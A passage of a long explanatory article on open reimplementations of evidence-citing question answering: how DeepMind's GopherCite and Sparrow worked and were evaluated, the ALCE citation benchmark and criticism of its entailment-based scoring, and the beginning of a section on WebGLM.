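# Open reimplementations of evidence-citing question answering after GopherCite and Sparrow

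## GopherCite and Sparrow: how they worked and what was released

Evidence-citing question answering means answering a question in ordinary language and showing the supporting text next to the answer. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Such a model often writes fluent but wrong answers that look just like correct ones. A quoted source lets the reader check an answer without starting a search from scratch.

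In 2022 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, described two systems that answer questions and cite evidence. GopherCite, described in March, answered single questions, while Sparrow, described in September, held conversations. Both used Google Search to find evidence and were trained on the judgements of paid raters. DeepMind never made either available to the public. University groups and developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) have since built their own citing systems, mostly from the descriptions in the two papers.

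### From a question to a quoted answer

GopherCite was built on Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Gopher alone could give false answers. The announcement blog post, *GopherCite* by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), compares the two systems on how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but Lake Placid did not host the 1936 games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the correct years.

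The difference came from retrieval. A retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and the generator, a language model, uses their text to write the answer and its citation. GopherCite used Google Search as its retriever. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that the system forwards the user's question word for word, whereas WebGPT, which OpenAI developed around the same time, learned to write its own queries. The team sometimes added a site filter. They limited results to Wikipedia for much of the data from one question set, and they excluded Reddit for another set, which came from a Reddit forum, so that the search could not return the forum's own answers.

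The system takes up to ten search results, extracts the text of each page and keeps a long stretch around the snippet that Google displayed. The generator then cycles through the pages, writing one candidate answer from each page in turn. With ten pages and 64 candidates, each page gets six or seven candidates. Each candidate uses only one page, so an answer cannot combine facts from two sources. A second, much smaller network of 7 billion parameters, the reward model, scores all the candidates, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Sampling many answers and returning the best-scored one is called reranking, and the GopherCite paper writes "top@64" for a choice among 64. The system can also reply "I don't know" when the best score falls below a threshold, but the headline results come from runs in which it had to answer every question.

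GopherCite writes its answer and evidence as a single string, in a format the team named inline evidence. The string contains a claim in angle brackets, a document title in round brackets and a verbatim quote in square brackets, with percent signs marking off the parts. In the paper's example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog." and the title is "Scooby-Doo". The quote, a full sentence from that article, lists the show's teenagers and ends with "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo." Software can split the string at the marks and display the claim as a chat message with the quote in a box beside it.

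The order of the slots has consequences. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole string splits into two factors:

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\; P(e \mid a, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the retrieved text, $a$ the answer and $e$ the evidence. The model writes the answer first, then a quote to support it. This order makes it easy to score an answer on its own, or to supply an answer and have the model find a supporting quote. But the quote doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they train answer and evidence to agree and do not try to guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the answer.

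The format allows a check that the quote is real. A small program tracks which slot the generator is filling. It does not restrict the claim slot, but in the quote slot it blocks every token that would not continue an unbroken passage from the supplied documents. The program was a prototype, and during later training the team also had to penalise malformed strings, wrong titles and inexact quotes.

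### Training on the model's own filtered answers

No good collection of answers in this format existed when the project began. OpenAI had paid people to write demonstrations for WebGPT, an effective but expensive approach. Menick and colleagues instead had Gopher produce its own training data. They placed a few worked examples ahead of each new question (few-shot prompting) and collected tens of thousands of candidate answers from the unmodified model. Contractors then marked the good ones, and about 5,000 of those made up the first training set.

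The questions came mostly from two public sources. NaturalQuestions contains queries that people typed into Google Search, each with an answer from Wikipedia. ELI5 contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which usually call for a short explanation rather than a name or a date. For NaturalQuestions, the prompts drew on only five handwritten examples. ELI5 answers are longer and follow the wording of a source less closely, so the team got better results by having the model write only the claim and using a text-matching step to find the closest passage on the page. When the prompted model wrote its own quotes, it had trouble copying long ones exactly, so the team used the blocking program to keep them verbatim.

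The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on example inputs and desired outputs. The final version took only 60 steps of 128 examples each, covering 5,151 distinct question-and-answer pairs. Afterwards the model produced verbatim quotes about 75% of the time on unseen data, even with the blocking program switched off. The team stopped this early to keep the variety of the original model's output, because there is little point in drawing 64 samples and choosing one if the samples are all similar.

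The reward model started as a smaller model from the Gopher family. It learned to predict which of two answers to the same question a person would prefer and, as a side task, whether a person would accept an answer and its evidence. Its input is only the question, the claim and the quote, because the raters did not see the rest of the page either.

GopherCite's reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. According to the paper's appendix, people compared 27,425 of them, and the team generated the other 5,817 from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset of claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. The main text describes all the pairs as rated by humans. One method of generating pairs turned a claim into a yes-or-no question, attached the same quote to a "yes" and a "no", and marked whichever reply agreed with the label as the better one. Another paired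 a claim and its real quote with the same claim and a fake quote made of random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 of these pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time. Anyone rebuilding the reward model could therefore produce a little over a sixth of its data from a public dataset with a capable language model, without human raters.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The generator wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the generator towards high-scoring answers. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. This stage ran for 520 steps and used four ELI5 questions for every one from NaturalQuestions, so most questions required explanations.

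The team repeated the full cycle of sampling, rating and retraining four times on short-answer questions and then twice more on ELI5. In each round, raters judged the newest models, and their ratings were added to the data from earlier rounds. A group that trains once on a fixed dataset is using a simpler method, even if it copies every individual stage.

### What "supported and plausible" measures

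The main results depend on whether human raters judged an answer both plausible and supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the evidence shown is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, without outside information. Raters saw the claim, the page title and the quote, but no link, and were told not to look anything up.

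An answer can be plausible but unsupported, or supported but not plausible. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a web page saying so. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. Asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise date in 1977, which was plausible but unsupported because the lines of verse it quoted contain no date.

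Several baselines show that the rating changes with the evidence. Menick and colleagues paired correct reference answers from NaturalQuestions with deliberately crude evidence. When the evidence was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 3.5% of the answers passed. The pass rate was 19.1% with the article's first sentence and 51.3% with the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer.

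An answer can be supported by a quote and still be false. The team also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported and plausible. Across the whole set, 59.3% of answers were rated supported and plausible, but only 22.2% counted as both truthful and informative. Part of the reason is that hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of a true answer.

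To select raters, the researchers first rated 20 comparisons themselves, then gave the same 20 to 100 crowdworkers and kept the 24 who met an 85% threshold for agreement with them. Further rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human training ratings and judged the NaturalQuestions test. A wider pool, screened only by attention checks, judged the ELI5 test. Selecting raters for agreement with the researchers makes ratings consistent, but it also builds the researchers' own sense of "enough evidence" into the results. Another laboratory's raters could well judge this differently.

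### The headline scores

When GopherCite answered every question on NaturalQuestions, raters found 80.0% of its answers supported and plausible (90% confidence interval ±6.1 percentage points). The human reference, which pairs the dataset's short answer with the Wikipedia paragraph its annotators had picked, scored 83.5% (±5.7). These results cover only 115 of the original 307 questions, because raters could skip questions and the team kept only those for which every system under comparison had a rating. Raters accepted 92 of GopherCite's answers and 96 of the human reference's, a difference far too small to rank one above the other.

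GopherCite scored 66.9% (±7.0) on 121 ELI5 questions. The human answers, taken from Reddit, have no comparable score because they lack a separate quote for raters to check. Instead, the team merged GopherCite's claim and quote into one forum-style post and compared it with the top Reddit answer. Raters preferred GopherCite's post 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half.

The 80% NaturalQuestions score comes from the fine-tuned generator with 64 samples, and the 67% ELI5 score comes from the reinforcement-learning version with 16. The team chose those sample counts because they did best in tests on the same questions, which slightly inflates the scores. Both question sets are also filtered. The ELI5 subset keeps only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very short nor very long, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that this favours well-posed questions that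 a source can settle. The scores therefore don't measure performance on the full datasets, and they are not directly comparable with a later system's results on a different subset of either.

### What Sparrow changed

Six months later, a largely overlapping team applied the method to dialogue. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, which was built on Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher.

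GopherCite sends the user's question straight to Google, which doesn't work for follow-up questions that depend on earlier turns. In the Sparrow paper's opening example, a user asks about the International Space Station and then asks "What do they do up there?", which is useless as a search query. Sparrow therefore writes its own queries. It works on a transcript with four types of turn, for the user, the agent, a search query and a search result. The model can generate the query like any other turn, and ordinary software then fills in the result from Google.

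GopherCite's generator picks a quote from a long page, whereas Sparrow's receives a single fragment of up to 500 characters from around Google's snippet. Sparrow writes its answer from that fragment, which the interface then shows as the evidence. Glaese and colleagues dropped the quote-picking step because the dialogue history and the prompt already filled most of the model's context window. This makes Sparrow easier to copy but leaves the choice of passage to the search engine.

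To produce a reply, Sparrow samples four answers without any evidence. It also writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and samples one answer from each of the four fragments. That makes eight candidates ("@8" in the paper's notation). Two reward models rank them. One predicts which reply a person would prefer. The other estimates whether the reply keeps to a list of rules, such as not offering financial advice and not pretending to be human. The combined score is

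$$R = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\bar{R}_{pr}}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\mathrm{rule}_i} \right)^{1/n}$$

where $R_{pr}$ is the preference score of the candidate, $\bar{R}_{pr}$ is the average preference score on validation data, and each $R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the candidate obeys rule $i$. The first factor equals one half for a reply of average appeal. The second is a geometric mean, so a near-certain breach of a single rule can sink an otherwise attractive reply.

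The same ranking determines whether the user sees any evidence. If one of the four unsupported answers ranks highest, the user sees only the answer, which is appropriate for "How are you?" but not for a question about the radius of the Earth. Before seeing any reply, raters judged whether each turn called for a search, and Sparrow's behaviour matched their judgment on about 90% of 631 turns.

Sparrow's best-known result is that 78% of its answers were supported and plausible. DeepMind's 2022 public announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents*, presents this as how often Sparrow gives a plausible answer and supports it with evidence when asked a factual question. In the paper, the figure covers only the 220 turns on which raters wanted evidence and Sparrow supplied it, which it did on 84% of the turns that called for evidence. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly two thirds of factual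 turns with an acceptable answer and acceptable evidence. This slightly understates Sparrow's performance, because when Glaese and colleagues examined the turns without evidence, raters had changed their minds about half the time and agreed that none was needed. The paper also reports a 90% interval of plus or minus 2.8 points for the 78% figure, but 2.8 is one standard error, and the paper's own formula gives an interval of plus or minus 4.6 points for 220 turns.

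### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The papers are detailed. The GopherCite paper includes its prompts, the full instructions to raters, the learning rates and the size of each dataset. DeepMind also released GopherCite's answers to both sets of test questions and their ratings. For Sparrow, it released transcripts from a small study of correctness, with 100 conversations from Sparrow and 100 from a Chinchilla baseline without evidence. Some of the paper's authors had fact-checked these by hand and judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

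DeepMind did not release the weights of Gopher, Chinchilla or the reward models. It also withheld nearly all the human ratings, including the 27,425 comparisons used to train GopherCite's reward model and the preference and rule judgements used to train Sparrow's. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on both papers, described Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later told Time magazine that a private beta might come in 2023, as The Independent reported in *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* still gave the timing of a wider release as "sometime this year", but no public release followed.

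By mid-2023, Bing Chat, Google Bard and perplexity.ai were all answering questions with links to sources. Yet *HAGRID* (2023), a paper that introduces an open dataset of cited answers, lists GopherCite and WebGPT as closed-source and names the lack of public data as a main obstacle to building similar systems. For its dataset, four annotators spent about 1,400 hours, at $15.20 an hour, evaluating answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. They judged whether the cited passages supported the answer in 1,911 cases, far fewer than DeepMind's comparisons. Coman, Byrne and colleagues (2025) still found too little public preference data for judging answers based on retrieved text, and made about 4,000 training examples by converting existing question-answering datasets.

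No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the full GopherCite recipe on its own test questions. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues came closest when they repeated GopherCite's original rating procedure on the 121 ELI5 questions to compare it with Sparrow. Raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers (±7.4 points) supported and plausible, down from 66.9% six months earlier. Chance could explain a drop of that size on so few questions, but the drop is still a reason not to read much into small gaps between GopherCite and later systems. A version of Sparrow that always searched and chose among four answers scored 54% on the same test, but raters preferred its answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time.

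Outsiders could re-rate the released answers, but this would test only the raters' judgments, not the training. An exact rerun would require Gopher, the original ratings and Google's search results as they stood in early 2022, and those results may be permanently lost. "Reimplementation" therefore has a looser meaning here than is usual in software. It covers work that rebuilds the task, answering questions with evidence a reader can check, or part of the method, such as training on filtered model output or reranking by a learned score. Each group that has tried this has had to choose its own questions, documents and judges.

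## The view that progress needed a shared public test: the ALCE benchmark

Because each group picked its own questions, documents and judges, nobody could tell whether a new citing system beat an old one. Gao, Yen and two Princeton colleagues made this their main complaint about the field in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). They named GopherCite and WebGPT as the work closest to their own and gave three reasons why outsiders could not build on either. Both systems relied on commercial search engines, whose results nobody else can reproduce; their models and training data were closed; and paid raters scored their answers, which is expensive and hard to repeat in the same way. They argued that the lack of an automatic score was holding such systems back.

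In May 2023, Gao and colleagues published ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) to provide a shared test. It consists of a public set of questions, two fixed corpora (the text collections that a retriever searches) and a scoring program that anyone can run. It includes no training data, and nearly all the systems they tested were existing models, prompted without further training.

### The standard behind the score

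A scoring program needs a definition of support, and Google researchers had written one in December 2021. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

In their example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and says that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album was released passes, although the listener has to do a subtraction. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested alone, so the rater first works out from the conversation who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to, then tests the full version. Some cases require judgement. A source that lists the running times of three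 films supports a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the listener knows that those three films make up the trilogy. The test does not cover whether the source is right, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to other measures.

A year later, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), also at Google, built a task around this standard in *Attributed Question Answering*. A system receives a question from NaturalQuestions and returns a short answer with a pointer to one paragraph in a Wikipedia snapshot from October 2021. For each main system, five raters judged each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decided. Bohnet and colleagues wrote that GopherCite's 80% was hard to interpret because its test had lost so many questions. They released all their systems' answers with the ratings.

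Bohnet and colleagues also tested an automatic substitute for the raters, called AutoAIS. It uses an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether a text supports a statement. The model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on public datasets of sentence pairs, labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Across systems, AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores, compared with only 0.45 for the older method of checking answers against a reference answer. But AutoAIS agreed with people much less on individual questions, and they advised against giving much weight to any single judgment.

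Their results also showed that a system could match the reference answers more often than another but support its own answers with evidence less often. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered from memory, and a retriever then looked for a paragraph to support the answer. PaLM matched the reference answer on 49.5% of questions, and raters found 55.6% of its answers attributable to the paragraph. A system that retrieved first and then wrote its answers with a 3-billion-parameter model matched the reference on 41.1% of questions, but raters found 65.5% of its answers attributable.

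### Three thousand questions and two frozen libraries

One short answer with one paragraph is the simplest possible case. ALCE asks for longer answers that draw on several sources, with citations for each sentence. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets:

- **ASQA** contains ambiguous questions. "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of 1776 or the treaty of 1783, and a full answer gives both.
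- **QAMPARI** asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. A question has 13 correct entries on average, scattered over different pages.
- **ELI5** is the set of Reddit questions that DeepMind also used.

For the ASQA and QAMPARI questions, the corpus is a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. For ELI5, it is Sphere, a filtered copy of a public web crawl with 899 million passages, from which Gao and colleagues removed all Reddit pages. Every passage is 100 words long, short enough for a person to check quickly and for several to fit into a model's limited input. Bing Chat, by contrast, cited whole web pages at the time. The system may cite up to three passages for each sentence, or for each list entry in QAMPARI.

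ALCE scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. For fluency it uses MAUVE, a statistic that compares the overall distribution of machine-written and human-written texts. The measure of correctness depends on the dataset. For ASQA, it is the share of the reference short answers that appear word for word in the response. For QAMPARI, ALCE compares the response's list with the reference list and gives full recall for at least five correct entries, since few users want a full list of 13.

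ELI5 has no short reference answers, so Gao and colleagues had an OpenAI model break each Reddit answer into three claims. The score is the share of those claims that the system's answer implies, according to an entailment model. Gao and colleagues checked 120 claims by hand and found 112 relevant and faithful to the original answer. The entailment model classified 80% of a similar sample correctly.

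### How ALCE scores a citation

For citations, ALCE uses a publicly released entailment model of the same type as the one behind AutoAIS. Write $\phi(\text{text}, s)$ for its output, which is 1 if the text supports statement $s$ and 0 if not. Let $C_i$ be the set of passages that sentence $s_i$ cites. The sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and all its cited passages, joined together, support it:

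$$C_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1$$

Otherwise its recall is 0. The recall of the whole answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision is meant to catch padding. A citation $c$ counts as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

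Citation precision is the average score of all citations in the answer. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. If two passages each fully support the sentence, both score 1, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize an answer for citing a second source.

Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first cites passages A and B. Passage A supports the sentence on its own, while B is unrelated to it. The two together support the sentence, so its recall is 1. A scores 1 for precision, and B scores 0 because it doesn't support the sentence alone and A is enough without it. The second sentence cites only passage C, which does not support it, so its recall is 0 and C's precision is therefore 0 as well. Citation recall for the whole answer is 1/2, because one of the two sentences is supported, and citation precision is 1/3, because one of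 the three citations scores 1.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored

The basic system gave the model the five best-matching passages, instructions and two worked examples. The first row of the table shows ChatGPT's scores with this system, and the other four rows show scores with a different model, number of passages or method. Each cell gives correctness, citation recall and citation precision, in per cent.

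| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 / 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.8 / 20.5 / 20.9 | 12.0 / 51.1 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 / 68.5 / 75.6 | 22.2 / 25.9 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 44.0 / 50.1 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 / 73.0 / 76.5 | 29.6 / 27.4 / 28.5 | 18.3 / 48.5 / 53.4 |
| ChatGPT, searching as it writes | 32.4 / 58.3 / 58.2 | 17.2 / 14.9 / 14.9 | 13.4 / 45.6 / 43.7 |
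| ChatGPT from memory, citations added later | 38.3 / 26.7 / 26.7 | 32.9 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 18.6 / 15.5 / 15.5 |

About half of either model's sentences on ELI5 lacked full support, as did roughly three quarters or more of the list entries on QAMPARI. GPT-4 was a little more accurate than ChatGPT when both had five passages, but fewer of its sentences on ASQA and ELI5 had full support. The low correctness scores on ELI5 make the answers look worse than they are, because they measure how many points from one particular Reddit answer the system made, and a good explanation can make other points.

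WebGPT had learned to write its own search queries, and Gao and colleagues tried something similar by letting ChatGPT search between sentences. Citation scores fell on all three datasets. The paper reports in its text that correctness fell on ASQA and ELI5, but its table shows a small rise on ELI5 and a fall on QAMPARI. After reading the outputs, Gao and colleagues concluded that the model had trouble writing detailed questions before it had seen any passages. The queries also ran only over the 100 passages already retrieved for the original question, because this had worked better than searching the whole corpus. A query could therefore move a low-ranked passage to the top but could not find a new one. Because the test covered only one model, from March 2023, and restricted its searches so tightly, it is weak evidence against letting models search in general.

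The system in the last row wrote its answer from memory, and a retriever then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On ASQA its correctness was about two points below the basic system's, but its citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for the basic system. On the other two datasets it was more correct than the basic system, but its citations were still far worse. Its QAMPARI lists averaged 17 entries, compared with five for the basic system, and about the same share were correct. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages often distracted the model when it was given documents. Without documents, it wrote sentences that were often true but resembled nothing in the retrieved passages, so there was no good citation to add. PaLM had shown the same gap between correctness and citation quality in Google's study.

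Later models cite better. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) scored citations on a scale from 0 to 1 over 3,000 questions, some of them from ASQA and ELI5. GPT-4o reached 0.90 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, reached 0.72. Their scorer was built on GPT-4o, which may have inflated GPT-4o's score.

### Do people agree with the program?

Gao and colleagues paid workers to judge answers to 100 ASQA and 100 ELI5 questions. For ChatGPT on ASQA, the workers rated 74.7% of sentences as fully supported, and the program classified 75.3% that way. For Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, the figures were 51.6% and 50.3%. On ELI5, the two methods came within about two points of each other for both models. The gap was wider for a third system, which had used ALCE's recall score to choose among its drafts. Bohnet and colleagues had met the same problem with AutoAIS,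 and asked anyone who builds the classifier into a system not to grade that system with it.

Agreement on individual cases was lower. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. When the program flagged a citation as irrelevant, people disagreed with that judgment about a third of the time.

Much of that error comes from partial support. For example, a sentence might say that the United States declared independence in 1776 and that a treaty followed in 1783. Passages A and B both describe the declaration, and passage C describes the treaty. No passage supports the whole sentence alone, but C supports it together with either A or B. A and B therefore each count as irrelevant, because removing either one leaves the sentence supported. The sentence has perfect recall and a precision of only 1/3,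 although a human reader would find all three citations useful. Removing either A or B would raise precision to 1.

Gao and colleagues knew of this flaw but could not fix it, because no classifier of the time could recognise partial support and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Current models can recognise partial support, at least on short quotes. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims, a language model sorted 70 claim-quote pairs into full, partial and no support. Its agreement with two human annotators (kappa) was 0.86 and 0.81, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.85.

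A benchmark also has to withstand cheating. Gao and colleagues tried two obvious cheats on ASQA, one that returns the top retrieved passage as the answer and cites it, and one that returns only the passage's first two sentences. Both get citation scores of about 99%, because a text always supports itself. The two-sentence cheat is easy to detect because it scores only 18.9% on correctness, against ChatGPT's 40.4%. The whole-passage cheat scores 35.1%, which is better than some of the real systems, and only its score on MAUVE, the fluency measure, reveals the problem (20.8 against ChatGPT's 66.6). But Gao and colleagues trust MAUVE the least of their measures. They call it sensitive to length and possibly unstable, and they use it mainly as a sanity check. A cheat that trimmed the passage to a natural length would be a tougher test of the benchmark.

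### How this differs from GopherCite's rating

GopherCite's raters passed or failed a whole answer. ALCE averages over sentences, so an answer with one supported and one unsupported sentence gets 50% for citation recall, whereas DeepMind's raters should have failed it. GopherCite also had to support its answer with a quotation from a single page, while an ALCE system can cite up to 300 words for each sentence, which is easier for the system but gives the reader more to check. ChatGPT's 73.6% on ASQA and GopherCite's 80.0% on NaturalQuestions therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

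ALCE has no equivalent of GopherCite's "plausible" rating. GopherCite's answer about strawberry seeds, which DeepMind's raters found supported but not plausible, would get full marks on ALCE's citation score. Such an answer could lose marks only on the correctness score, which requires a reference answer written in advance. GopherCite's rating needs no reference answers, so raters can apply it to any new question.

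Workers in the ALCE study rated how helpful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and on ELI5 every system averaged between 3.5 and 3.6. Yet they judged that the citations fully supported 51% of ChatGPT's sentences and only 13% of Vicuna's. People found the answers about equally helpful whether or not the citations supported them, which is a good reason to score the citations separately.

Neither method protects against a bad source. An entailment model would have accepted GopherCite's Red Bull answer just as DeepMind's raters did.

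### How widely researchers use ALCE

ALCE became the most widely shared test in its field, though papers in the field rarely use the same tests. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers they had found by February 2025. Twelve used ALCE's full set of scores, nine used it as a benchmark, and others used only its citation scores. The review counted 300 different metrics. Only one other scoring framework and one other benchmark appeared in more than one paper.

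Researchers were still using ALCE in 2026. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports results on all three datasets under ALCE's original settings. *FineRef* (2026) uses ASQA and ELI5 with the same type of 11-billion-parameter entailment model, and its results table lists ChatGPT at 73.1 and GPT-4 at 71.9 on ASQA. Each figure is an average of the model's 2023 recall and precision scores. Researchers can therefore compare a new system with one from three years earlier without rerunning the old one, as Gao and colleagues wanted. Reusing old scores also means that new methods still get credit for beating a version of ChatGPT from early 2023.

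Other groups reuse only parts of ALCE. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) reuses the lists of retrieved passages so that every system it compares has the same evidence. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adapts the two citation scores to study what happens when software shortens the passages first. *CAGE* (2026) splits the questions into answerable and unanswerable ones and puts 793 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions in the unanswerable group, presumably because the retrieved passages lack the necessary information. If that is right, the original ALCE scores on ELI5 come largely from questions that a careful system would have declined to answer.

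### The case against the entailment judge

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, made the most detailed case against scoring citations by entailment. They had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers from four models and measured how well various metrics correlated with those ratings on 1,000 of the answers. ALCE's citation recall had a correlation of 0.41 for single sentences and 0.22 for whole answers. Their own metric, in which GPT-4o reads all the retrieved passages and proposes corrections to the citations, reached 0.73 and 0.67.

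They trace the gap to the classifier's lack of context. It receives one sentence at a time, so it cannot identify what "It" refers to in "It establishes the concept of inertia". Rashkin and colleagues required human raters to work out such references before judging support, but the automatic version omits this step. ALCE also requires a citation for every sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues' annotators traced 13% of statements to something other than the retrieved passages, such as a calculation from an earlier sentence. Any supporting passage earns full marks, even a science-fiction film script when a physics text was available.

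These correlations overstate the failure somewhat. The annotators followed guidelines from the same team that built the winning metric, and those guidelines penalise redundant citations and reward credible sources, neither of which ALCE is designed to measure. But a third metric, fairly close in design to ALCE's recall, reached correlations of 0.61 and 0.53, which closes well over half the gap. It uses GPT-4o as the judge, allows for partial support and does not penalise sentences that need no citation for lacking one. So the old classifier and its strict rule seem to lose a good deal of information.

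Some recent work still uses entailment models. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), a study of citation across languages, used one to filter its test statements and reports high agreement with human annotators, but the filter kept 96% of the statements, so few of them were hard to classify. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes two main directions for newer metrics: replacing the entailment model with a large language model, and splitting sentences into single claims before checking them.

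A large language model is also an unreliable judge of single citations. The best evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's human assessors on answers from 45 systems. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label (full, partial or no support) for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Agreement rose to 72% on a further set of pairs for which the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, though the label may have swayed them. GPT-4o tended to choose "partial support" where the assessors chose "no support". The two still ranked the systems in much the same order.

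The original assessors were sometimes wrong. Another person judged 537 of the disputed pairs and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed support in the middle of a passage. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with a language-model judge on 69% of them about whether the citations gave full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. This level of agreement may be good enough for ranking systems, but it isn't good enough for telling a reader that a particular citation is sound.

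A better judge of whether a source supports a claim would still not show whether the model had used that source. Schreieder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallat and co-authors in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. ALCE cannot detect such citations, and neither could GopherCite's raters.

TREC now runs the closest thing to a successor to ALCE, and it has brought back human assessors. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe a test that has 105 questions, each two or three sentences long, and drew more than 150 submissions. Every system must write an answer of at most 400 words and cite passages from the same public web corpus sentence by sentence. The evaluation combines human and automatic judgements and measures how well they agree. Groups without a retriever can enter a separate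 task in which everyone receives the same ranked passages, so that differences in the answers come only from the generator.

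## The view that small open models can be taught to cite: Self-RAG and WebGLM

ALCE gave outside groups a benchmark but no training data, and the strongest systems in its results table ran on OpenAI's closed models. In 2023 two university-led teams tried to teach models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to cite evidence, a small fraction of Gopher's 280 billion parameters. Both teams thought suitable training data could replace a laboratory's scale and paid raters.

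GopherCite's training supports this view, since about 5,000 approved answers were enough to teach it to quote its sources verbatim most of the time. Citing therefore looks like a behavior that a model can learn from examples. It does not obviously require a large store of knowledge, because the facts are in the retrieved passages. The expensive part is the human work of writing or approving example answers and then comparing answers. By early 2023, commercial language models could do both jobs passably for the price of an API call. If their output is good enough after filtering, a small group needs only an open pretrained model, a search tool and careful data cleaning.

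### WebGLM: machine-written answers and forum votes

WebGLM, released in June 2023 by Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, was modeled on WebGPT, which OpenAI had described in December 2021. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that operates a simple web browser by typing commands to search, open a link, scroll or save a quote, and then writes an answer with references. OpenAI hired experts to demonstrate the browsing and to write and compare answers. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, then used a reward model trained on the comparisons to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers. On OpenAI's 272 published demo questions, the 175-billion-parameter version averaged about four searches and seven opened links per question.

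Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) estimate in *WebGLM* that this browsing takes about 52 seconds per question, compared with about 5 seconds for their own system. Their system searches Google once and passes the five best paragraphs to a 10-billion-parameter generator.

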